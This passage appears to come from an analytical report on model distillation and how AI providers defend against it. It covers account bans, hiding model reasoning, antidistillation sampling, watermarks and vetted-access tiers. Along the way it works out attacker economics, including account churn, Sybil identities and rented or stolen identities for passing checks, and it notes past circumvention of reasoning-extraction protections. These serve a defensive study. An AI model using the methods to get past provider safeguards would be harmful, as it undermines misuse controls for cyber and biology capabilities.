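The Zhipu row is based on the assumption that its 273 accounts sent all the exchanges Anthropic counted in that part of the operation. A low yield does not necessarily mean Anthropic banned the accounts quickly, because an operator may spread its work across many accounts or keep some in reserve.

At Alibaba's peak pace, an account would take about 32 hours to send 1,150 requests. Banning it after two hours would reduce the yield by 94%, if Alibaba could not use more accounts or send requests faster.

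The operator would have to open 1,750 accounts an hour, or 42,000 a day, to keep 3,500 running if each lasted two hours. If each lasted 30 days, it would have to open about 117 a day. Collecting all 151 million exchanges at 71 per account would take 2.1 million accounts, more than Anthropic banned in six months for all violations combined. Even a very capable proxy service would probably struggle to supply that many.

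The other way to compensate is to send requests faster. At 360 requests an hour, an account would collect over 700 exchanges in two hours. But the American agencies' advisory lists a new account that immediately runs at full speed among its warning signs. A usage cap limits how much an account can collect even if nobody notices it. A tight cap on every new account would inconvenience legitimate customers, though, including companies with a large job to run on their first day.

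These calculations assume that every account lasts two hours. If a provider bans 90% of accounts within two hours but misses the other 10% for 30 days, accounts last about 74 hours on average and yield about 2,600 exchanges each. Nearly 98% of the harvest then comes from the accounts the provider missed. A provider that reports how quickly it usually bans accounts should therefore also report how long the longest-lasting 10% survive.

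Measuring the speed of bans in hours can also be misleading. The accounts in Moonshot's relay each averaged one request about every four hours. A typical account might have sent only one request in its first two hours, leaving no pattern to detect. A provider could ban such an account that early only if its payment details or network address had already exposed it.

Filters matter much more when the harvester wants something restricted. Kaunismaa and colleagues initially had 99.92% of their requests refused. At that rate, collecting 1,000 answers at 71 requests per account would take about 17,600 accounts, compared with 14 if there were no filter. A harvester who could switch to permitted questions, as that team did, would need far fewer than 17,600.

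### Fast bans and the three attackers

If the provider banned accounts after two hours, a novice with one or two accounts working at Alibaba's pace would collect between 71 and 143 exchanges. That is well short of 1,000, and opening a dozen more accounts would take effort and create links the provider could find. Bans this fast would probably stop a novice the provider had noticed. But a novice does not need to work at Alibaba's pace, and someone asking questions as slowly as a student would give the provider much less reason to look.

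A fast ban could greatly reduce how much a criminal group collects with stolen credentials. A group that sent 36 requests an hour through a stolen key for three weeks, about as long as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used theirs, would collect about 18,000 exchanges. A ban after two hours would limit it to about 70. However, the provider has a reason to hesitate, because disabling the key also cuts off the company it belongs to. A terrorist group that wants only a few specific answers may also get them long before any ban.

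A well-funded laboratory could afford to replace banned accounts for some time. At an illustrative $5 per account, Alibaba's 2.1 million replacements would cost about $10.6 million, which a company of its size might manage. Finding millions of usable identities and payment methods would be harder. Fast bans could therefore make a general harvest of 151 million exchanges impractical, or push the laboratory towards buying transcripts collected by others.

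A state that wanted only a narrow set of biology answers would pay much less. At the same invented price, the 14 accounts needed for 1,000 unfiltered answers would cost $70. A pool of 5,000 accounts could collect about 357,000 exchanges even if each account lasted only two hours and the operator never replaced one. To stop a harvest of 1,000 answers, the provider would have to refuse the questions or recognise the accounts before they sent many requests.

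## Withholding the model's reasoning

A provider that can't stop someone from collecting a model's answers can still make each answer less useful for training by withholding the reasoning behind it.

### Why the reasoning is worth more

A student model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. If a hard problem comes with only the answer "37", the student has almost nothing to learn from and can't see how the number was reached. A reasoning trace gives it hundreds of small predictions to learn from, most of them fairly easy given the line before. As KultureGeek points out, a trace also shows how the teacher model breaks a problem down, uses a tool or corrects a mistake. In the school arithmetic experiment in *The Distillation Game*, a small model scored about 3% after training on bare answers and above 50% after training on traces.

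Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation, according to The Tribune. Moonshot tried to collect them in the later phase of the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. natolambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that they are mainly valuable at the stage of training when a developer first teaches a model to reason by showing it worked examples.

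Providers can show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace or only the answer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection this gives. The researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a stronger open model's full reasoning traces in mathematics, and another copy on only the information in its summaries and final answers. Immediately afterwards, the copy trained on full traces did better. The researchers then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. On the two harder tests, the gap nearly disappeared, and both copies beat a model that had never learned from the stronger one. The results were similar when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini took the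 stronger model's place.

A little probability explains why the summaries were enough. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a student model has a 0.01% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 64 attempts will produce a success less than 1% of the time, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. If the chance is 1%, they will produce one about 47% of the time. The teacher's material only has to help the student succeed occasionally, and a rough idea of the teacher's reasoning may do that as well as the exact words.

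The experiment tested only small student models, and only on mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On easier problems, the student trained from summaries sometimes lost more of what it had previously learned. A harvester who lacks the resources for the further training would still be at some disadvantage with only summaries.

### How providers keep it back

Claude, GPT and Gemini models hide their full reasoning from users and return a summary of it with the complete answer. Among the three models Javaheri and colleagues tested, Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest.

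To continue a long task, a model needs its earlier reasoning, but the provider does not always store the conversation. The customer's software often keeps it and sends it back with each new request. Providers therefore attach the full reasoning trace in encrypted form, so the customer holds a copy that only the provider's servers can read.

Anthropic restricts what customers can do with encrypted copies of a model's reasoning. Customers may not edit earlier parts of a conversation, and only certain Anthropic models may read a given copy. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the copy, so an operator with many unconnected accounts can no longer pass encrypted reasoning freely between them.

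The two-stage classifier backs up these rules by screening for direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic describes it as "roughly as robust" as its bioweapons filters, with a false-positive rate of under 0.1%. These attempts are easier to filter than dual-use questions because few ordinary customers need the hidden trace word for word. Outside researchers circumvented earlier versions of these protections on Claude and GPT models, though Google had already fixed the same weakness in Gemini.

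### What fell by 90 to 99%

In its post of 12 October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure counts only reasoning tokens, which do not include final answers or code. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The short description attached to Anthropic's post claims a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". The token count does not support that claim, because it would fall to zero for a harvester who gave up on Claude's reasoning but went on collecting its answers.

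The word "before" does not specify the period, but the dates of the measures limit it. The rule on altering earlier context applies to accounts created since 31 August, and Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests on 24 September. If Anthropic took its measurement after both were in force, it had at most 18 days of data, and harvesters had no longer than that to adapt. According to Clubic, Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how long the protections will remain effective against new techniques.

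Anthropic can attribute tokens to distillers only when it has recognised the distillers. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, accordingly writes of "suspected" extraction. With undetected campaigns included, the real reduction is

1 − (A + V) / (B + U)

where B and A are the detected amounts before and after the change, and U and V are the undetected amounts before and after it.

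Suppose, using invented numbers, that detected extraction fell from 100 million tokens a day to 1 million, a reduction of 99%. If an undetected campaign took another 50 million a day throughout, total extraction from Claude fell by only 66%. If there was no such campaign before, but harvesters then moved 30 million tokens a day to accounts that Anthropic has not recognised, the total fell by 69%. The published figure could also understate the fall, if Anthropic got better at recognising distillers and so counted a larger share of the later extraction. Some harvesters may also have moved to other providers, which reduces the loss from Claude without reducing what they collect.

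Even at face value, the reduction matters much more to some harvesters than to others. A hundredth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still be about 1.5 million. A cut that deep could ruin a campaign to improve a model's general abilities, but someone who needs only about 1,000 answers, as in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry estimate, could still have far more than enough.

### OpenAI and Google

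OpenAI tested its own protections in a laboratory by having automated attackers try to recover reasoning that a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. The attackers adapted as they went. OpenAI reports that they succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, but 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards.

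This is a 270-fold drop, but it does not mean OpenAI's defences are better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's test can include attacks that would go unnoticed on a live service, which Anthropic's count cannot. But OpenAI's test covers only what its own attackers tried, while Anthropic's count reflects what real harvesters did. An average can also hide a single strong method. If one attack in a hundred worked 20% of the time and the rest never did, the average would be 0.2%, and a harvester would use the one that worked.

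Google used to show users Gemini's reasoning, then quickly began hiding it, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The campaign Google disclosed in February was an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning. All three companies therefore take much the same approach, showing customers the answer and a summary of the reasoning.

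### Reasoning that is harder to learn from

A provider could instead show the reasoning but make it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known way to do this. Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. The method shifts these probabilities towards tokens that are still plausible but would harm a student trained on them. In simplified form,

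new weight of w = p(w) × e^(λ × h(w))

Here p(w) is the token's original probability, h(w) estimates how much training on the token would harm a student model, and λ sets the strength. The provider doesn't know what model the harvester is training, so it estimates h(w) with its own stand-in student.

Suppose the teacher normally writes "so" 60% of the time and "then" 40% of the time. If h is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", and λ is 1, the weight of "then" rises from 0.4 to about 1.09, so the teacher writes it 64% of the time. A reader would not notice one such choice, but a long trace contains thousands of them.

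Raising λ also makes the teacher worse. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. Students trained on the altered traces at first did worse than one trained on unaltered traces, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings nearly caught up. They also did better than a model given only reinforcement learning, so the harvester still gained from the altered data. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher useless to customers. The student had only half a billion parameters and the teacher 1.5 billion, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models. But a provider would probably not accept even the 10% loss.

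*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) found that, with antidistillation sampling, a model could answer an English question correctly but switch to another language in its reasoning, a problem that accuracy scores don't show. The paper proposes a method meant to keep the reasoning fluent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each reasoning trace, which makes the tampering harder for a harvester to notice.

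Both address real weaknesses of the original method, but the objection that further training repairs the student still applies even if the trace is more readable. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence that way. They expect defences built on subtle patterns in text to be brittle, since rephrasing often destroys such patterns.

The method also needs room to choose between words that serve the reader equally well. A reasoning step usually leaves some room, but a laboratory protocol or a working program leaves much less. A provider that spoiled a protocol or program as training data for a student model would also spoil it for the scientist or engineer who asked for it.

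### Watermarks that reveal training

A watermark may let a provider prove later that someone trained on its outputs, though it doesn't prevent harvesting. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the one the company is adding to future models to comply with the EU AI Act. When two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a model normally chooses at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can test for. Google DeepMind published the underlying method in 2024 and has tried it on part of Gemini's traffic.

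Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains the standard test for a simpler kind of watermark, in which the key puts some of the possible next words on a "green list" and the model favours those. The tester feeds marked text to the suspect model and checks how many of its predicted next words are green. A model that has never met the watermark should choose green words only as often as chance allows, provided the tester leaves out cases where it could just copy a phrase from the text. The evidence is

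z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

where N is the number of predictions, G is how many are green, and γ is the share expected by chance. If γ is a half and 5,200 of 10,000 predictions are green, z is 4. Chance alone would produce a result that high about once in 30,000 tests.

In *TextSeal* (2026), all three watermarks tested passed from teacher to student. The probability of the strongest result arising by chance was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. But the test required the student's weights, which a provider has only if the harvester publishes them. *Watermark Basins* (2026) calls such a test idealised because the tester feeds the suspect model the same traces it trained on. Its own test uses only the suspect model's answers. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students trained only on an evaluator's scores, without seeing the teacher's text, also acquired a watermark. Continued training weakened the mark but left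 it detectable, and a deliberate attempt to remove it weakened it further. The finding about scores is relevant to DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic says used Claude to grade answers.

These results make it plausible that a provider could catch a large laboratory that publishes or sells a model trained on marked outputs. Detection is less likely for dual-use material. Anthropic's watermark is sparse in factual passages and has a negligible effect on code, where one wrong token can break the program. Completely rewriting the text removes the watermark. It also doesn't identify the customer, so a positive test would not show which account supplied the text. A small group that trained a virology assistant for its own use would never give anyone a model to test. OpenAI's watermarking focuses mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI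 detection* (2026).

### What developers lose

Developers who build on Claude have less information about what it did. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its developer may want to find the step where the reasoning went wrong, but a summary may omit that step. A security engineer who is told that a program is safe has the same trouble checking why. Asking Claude to include its reasoning in the answer can trigger the extraction classifier, as the scratchpad prompts did.

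The rules on moving and altering traces also forced several developers to change their software, according to Clubic. Under these rules, a company that transfers a long task to another organisation's account, or to a model that is not permitted to read the trace, may have to continue without the earlier reasoning.

Researchers who study how models reason have lost a source of data. Interconnects notes that prominent early work in the field built on Gemini's visible traces. Researchers can still use open models, which show their reasoning in full, but most people use other models. Summaries do benefit customers by helping to keep a model from leaking memorised passwords and API keys.

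### Dual-use answers without the reasoning

In Kaunismaa and colleagues' main experiment, the student models learned chemistry from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write a hidden reasoning trace. Everything they gained came from answers that any customer could read, so withholding reasoning would have made no difference. Newer models do more of their work in a hidden trace, and a harvester who gets only the final protocol may well learn less than one who also gets the trace. Nobody has measured the size of this difference for biology.

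The loss may differ between biology and cybersecurity. A computer can often check whether an exploit works, so a harvester could probably use reinforcement learning to make up for missing reasoning, much as Javaheri and colleagues did in mathematics. Checking a biology protocol takes a laboratory. But a useful biology answer has to state particular facts, even if the provider withholds the model's reasoning.

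OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many benign coding and defensive-security outputs may learn skills that also apply to attacks. In an internal study of how cyber capabilities transfer, it used the answers, summaries and tool interactions that users normally see as a baseline, and tested what the exact reasoning traces added. This is a sensible way to judge the defence, because a harvester would still get the visible material even if the defence worked perfectly. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government centre assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. It is unclear how much of that ability came from hidden reasoning, visible solutions or Zhipu's own work.

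A provider could go further and remove steps from the answers themselves. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher and a harvester might request in the same words. Omitting steps would hurt both, and the researcher could ask a competitor's model instead. Javaheri and colleagues consider it more sensible to block a whole dangerous domain, as Anthropic did with much of cybersecurity on Fable 5.

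Withholding reasoning also makes purchased transcripts less valuable, since a legitimate user's log contains only the summary and the answer, but it doesn't stop their sale. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites the sale of such logs as a reason providers will find it hard to stop distillation entirely. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that even measures that materially raise the cost of distillation, or substantially reduce the quality of the resulting models, are unlikely to remove the incentive. That seems right for a laboratory competing with Anthropic or OpenAI. A novice who can't train a student model further has fewer ways to make up for the missing reasoning, and might give up.

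## Identity checks and trusted-access tiers

Hiding a model's reasoning and blocking certain subjects affects every customer, including biologists and security engineers with good reasons to want more access. A provider that knows who its customers are can give some of them more access than others.

### From the request to the customer

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* argued that the risk from a cyber capability depends on who is using it and what evidence there is that they can be trusted, as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic came to a similar view about biology after its toxin investigations.

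Bayes' rule shows what vetting could add. In the earlier invented example, one request in 1,000 came from a harvester, and its wording did nothing to change those odds. Suppose that vetting admits 60% of legitimate security engineers and 1% of harvesters. The odds that an admitted customer's request comes from a harvester are then

(1 × 0.01) to (999 × 0.6)

or about 1 to 60,000. The provider now has a much better reason to answer. The calculation assumes that harvesters are no keener to apply than anyone else, which is optimistic, because some of them want exactly what a less restricted tier provides.

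### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce refusals, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. In April the company planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

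An individual applies for Daybreak Blue in five steps:

1. The applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by e-mail or text message. They register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key.
3. They verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this involves a government ID, KYC checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI runs the process through a company called Persona.
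4. They choose which security key to use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides whether to approve them. Passing the earlier steps does not guarantee approval.

A passkey replaces a password with a secret that a device uses to sign a fresh challenge at each login. On a physical key, the secret never leaves the device, so a thief can't copy it or trick the owner into typing it into a fake website. OpenAI requests signed information about the key's model and rejects passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. It first announced that individuals would need a hardware key from 1 September 2026, but later gave existing members until 1 October.

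Organisations instead apply through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about their security expertise, the work they want to do and the account they will use. After approval, Daybreak stays off by default until the administrator turns it on for particular employees or API projects. This keeps sensitive work apart from ordinary use, which should make both easier to monitor. Customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into products for their own customers.

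By late November 2026, OpenAI offered these levels of access:

| Access | Who can apply | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on newer general models too, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
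| Red with further approval | Approved Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, answered 95.0%. The test measures how often a model responds, so the figures don't show how many of the answers would work.

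Blue access turns off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps its refusal training, which alone stopped nearly all of these requests. Blue is meant for less aggressive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch has fixed a flaw. The leading models had been refusing defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

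### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic sells two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable is generally available and has strong filters. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says the company first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing.

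Anthropic's release was much narrower than OpenAI's. In April, OpenAI was planning for thousands of individual members, while Axios reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, the first model in the series. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a more open process. Security teams can apply through a Cyber Verification Program, which also unlocks advanced cyber capabilities on some other Anthropic models, and biologists can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some cyber customers can keep their zero-data-retention terms until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors prompts and answers inside their own infrastructure.

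Anthropic also checks the identity of some ordinary customers, such as suspected resellers. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic bans accounts that fail a check prompted by signs of abuse.

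OpenAI's applicants verify their identity to gain access, whereas a reseller suspected by Anthropic does so to keep its account. If the suspicion is wrong, asking the customer for a passport does much less damage than a ban. An operator with many disposable accounts can abandon any that Anthropic challenges, but it then has to replace them.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI has several access routes for life scientists. The one described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models, and people must apply on behalf of an organisation. Applicants must show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and that they have authority to apply. Their research must also fit the institution's mission. To reduce the risk of misuse by insiders, the terms call for ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person who oversees its use.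 The organisation must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

A second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires beneficial research, good governance and a secure environment with approved users. The company opened the programme to businesses in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for laboratories at American universities. OpenAI also offers select institutions its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and considers their biosafety and security controls.

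Anthropic moved more slowly. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that it set up its biology programme with the US government. Its *Expanding support for scientists* reports that it had enrolled the first participants, while other researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only its Opus models. Scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's cyber programme accepts individuals in its lower tier, but its biology programmes require an institution. The difference makes sense because many people who look for software flaws work alone, while serious biology usually needs a laboratory that someone else runs. Institutional checks are weaker evidence when the institution itself intends misuse, because a state weapons programme could have a plausible public mission, genuine scientists and excellent internal controls.

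### How one actor becomes many

A harvester that opens 1,000 accounts to look like 1,000 customers is carrying out a Sybil attack. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal directly with one another, one participant can almost always pose as several unless a trusted authority vouches for identities.

One obvious defence is to make every account prove that it has some resource, for example by solving a puzzle that occupies a computer for a minute. Douceur showed that an attacker can then present

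g = ⌊ρ⌋

identities, where ρ is the attacker's resources divided by those of the weakest participant the system must accept, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop, someone with the computing power of 10,000 old laptops can pass as 10,000 people. The limit applies only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If they take it at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computers and create as many identities as it likes.

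Letting existing members vouch for new ones has a similar weakness. If three members' approval is enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit any number of others.

An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer network to stop one person from opening many accounts, because it controls its own sign-up process. But it can't tell by itself whether two customers are the same person, so it relies on documents from authorities such as passport offices and company registries. How well the checks work depends on how reliable those documents are and whether the provider notices when someone reuses them.

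If the provider can't make false identities impossible, it can make them expensive. The cost of a harvest is roughly

cost = (answers wanted ÷ answers per account) × price per identity

If an account yields 71 answers before a ban, as in the earlier two-hour example, a campaign that wants about 100,000 answers needs about 1,400 accounts. These would cost about $7,000 at an illustrative price of $5 each, or $700,000 at $500 each. The table applies the same invented prices to a smaller and a larger harvest.

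| Answers wanted | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | $70 | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,400 | $7,000 | $700,000 |
| 151 million | 2.1 million | $10.6 million | $1.06 billion |

The $500 is what an attacker would pay for a false or borrowed identity that passes the check. Honest customers don't pay this because they already have a passport, and the check takes them a few minutes. Identity checks are attractive mainly because they burden attackers more than honest customers. A usage fee high enough to burden Alibaba would also drive away students.

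Even at $500 per identity, the smallest harvest is affordable. Clymer and colleagues' novice, with just under $30,000, could buy almost 60 identities and collect over 4,000 answers, well above the 1,000 that may be enough for a significant gain in chemistry. To keep this novice below 1,000, the provider would also have to limit each account to about 16 answers. It couldn't impose that limit across its whole service, but it might for a few sensitive subjects.

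How much an operator spends on identities also depends on whether the provider bans the account or the person. An operator who can open another account with the same passport pays for that identity only once, but one who is banned as a person has to buy a new identity each time.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Providers combine several kinds of evidence because each establishes something different.

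| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government document and selfie | A particular person was present at the check | Who uses the account afterwards, and for what |
| Company records | A registered organisation exists | Who controls it, and whether the applicant may act for it |
| Payment history | Someone has paid for the account over time | Whether the payer is also the user |
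| Hardware key | Whoever signed in had the physical key | Whether one person holds many keys or accounts |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a real person with only one credential from that issuer | The person's name, profession and intentions |

Company records are not fully reliable, because registering a company is easy in many countries. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. Payment history is harder to fake quickly, because an operator has to pay for months of ordinary use before an account looks established, but a stolen account already has that history.

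A hardware key does little against Sybil attacks. Keys cost far less than $500, and one person can own several. To protect privacy, a key normally creates a different credential for each account, so a provider may not notice that two accounts use the same key. A key is useful for tying later logins to an account whose owner has already passed an identity check.

Personhood credentials come closest to solving the problem Douceur described. An issuer would check that someone is a real person and give them a single digital credential. The holder could then prove to a provider, without giving their name, that they had not already opened an account. This would help the provider limit free accounts to one per person. The credential is less useful for deciding who should have access to an exploit-writing model, because the provider needs to know what the applicant does for a living. The issuer would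 also have to stop people from selling their credentials.

### Customers who pass the checks

A harvester can pass an identity check by using someone else's identity. Stolen documents are one way to do this, though a live selfie makes them harder to use. A willing person can also pass the check with their own face and a genuine document, then let the harvester use the account. Renting 14 identities this way seems quite practical, but renting 1,400 means dealing with 1,400 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme or take the money and disappear.

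An attacker can also take over an account after its owner has passed the identity check. Hardware keys make this much harder for accounts that people sign in to, but requests from software that uses an API key don't each require a tap on a hardware key, so someone who steals the API key may not need the hardware key. OpenAI therefore accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from an approved list of network addresses. A thief would have to send requests through the customer's network, which is possible but much harder than copying a key.

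Insiders need none of these tricks, because a researcher at an approved laboratory already has a real identity and employer, and permission to use the model. OpenAI's biology terms make the institution responsible for monitoring such people, which is sensible because colleagues know what someone is supposed to be working on. But a small company may have no one with the time to review thousands of exchanges.

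The hardest case is a verified customer that collects only answers it may lawfully see. A security company with Red access could use GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorised tests, save every answer and later train its own model on them. Each request would fit the approved purpose. A contract can forbid the training, and if the provider discovers it, verification means there is a named company to sue. That should discourage a business with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would have little effect on a shell company or a state.

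### Why fewer refusals need closer monitoring

A customer in a more permissive tier avoids many of the refusals that would slow collection. Suppose a harvester wants 1,000 answers to the advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's test. The completion rate with standard access is 1.5%, so the harvester would need about 67,000 requests, which would take one account 77 days at the pace of Alibaba's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95%, so the harvester would need about 1,050 requests, which one account could send in 30 hours.

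Good vetting can, on average, offset the trusted-access model's higher completion rate. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes about 63 times as many advanced requests as GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, but in the invented example, vetting made a request 60 times less likely to come from a harvester. Out of a million advanced requests, harvesters would get about 15 answers under either arrangement, while legitimate users would get about 950,000 from GPT-5.6-Cyber, compared with 15,000 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

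That is a strong case for trusted access, but it also shows that vetting alone may not reduce the harvest. The average also hides how concentrated the harvesting could become. The 15 answers might be spread over many harvesters who each collect little under standard access, while in the permissive tier they could all go to one customer who collects a great deal.

Monitoring should be easier in a small tier. If a provider has 1,000 vetted customers and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, investigators have ten innocent cases to examine, compared with the thousands expected on the main service. They can also check a customer's requests against the work described in its application. If a company approved to test banking software asked for thousands of exploits against industrial equipment, that would be suspicious.

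Volume limits are harder to set. A single security test can take an AI agent thousands of steps, so a flat limit on requests could stop legitimate work halfway through. A limit based on the size of the team and its stated project would disrupt less of this work. OpenAI lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations as its controls on Daybreak. Customers also have ordinary usage limits, but OpenAI's announcement describes no limits specifically to prevent bulk collection.

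### No observed attempts on Mythos

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every distillation attack it had detected since February targeted its generally available models, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Although weaker than it sounds, this is the best real-world evidence that restricting access deters harvesters.

Few organisations could have attempted harvesting. If about 190 had access, and harvesters were as common among them as in the earlier invented example (20,000 in 10 million accounts), we would expect about 0.4 harvesters and a 68% chance of finding none, even if vetting had no effect. The numbers are rough and organisations aren't accounts, but finding no harvesters in such a small group is unsurprising.

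Harvesters also had less reason to target Mythos than its capabilities suggest. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, and anyone could buy access to it. A laboratory that wanted to improve its own model's programming or reasoning could collect answers from Fable without applying for access. Mythos was worth the extra trouble mainly for the cyber and biology answers that Fable's filters block.

Zhipu wanted cyber answers, and after it gave up on Fable, Mythos would have been an obvious next choice if Zhipu's staff could have opened an account. Anthropic saw no sign that they tried, which suggests that restricted access can keep a determined laboratory away, at least while easier targets exist.

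An attempt may have gone undetected, because a vetted customer saving its own answers would look nothing like the proxy networks Anthropic usually finds. The September report also covers activity only up to August, when fewer customers had access to Mythos.

### Exclusion, privacy and private gatekeepers

Trusted-access programmes leave out some of the people they are meant to help. An independent security researcher can't apply for Daybreak Red, however good their record. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and a person whose workplace manages their account may not be able to turn on the security settings that the individual route requires. OpenAI once removed access from some Blue members because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, without promising to restore their access.

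Fable 5's filters still block ordinary professional work in biology, and Anthropic plans to fix this through vetted access, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Until a laboratory qualifies, it has to use a weaker model or a competitor's.

The companies can reply that nobody loses the ordinary service and that access is widening. Better filters also mean that people without trusted access lose less. Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards mistakenly block 60% fewer benign requests, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. These replies are fair, but a researcher in an unsupported country has less reason to be reassured by them than a large company does.

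Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about how the companies involved will store and use their data. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that some laws treat as biometric data. If these measurements leak, users can't change their faces the way they would change a password.

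Anthropic responds that it asks for the minimum it needs, does not train models on the data and leaves ID images and selfies on Persona's systems. It can view them there, for instance when reviewing an appeal. Keeping the images with Persona limits the number of copies but makes Persona an attractive target, since OpenAI also relies on it. Checking only customers who are under suspicion or want sensitive capabilities would expose fewer people's data than checking everyone.

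Critics can also ask why private companies should decide who gets powerful defensive tools. OpenAI says it wants to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" by using objective criteria such as identity checks. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

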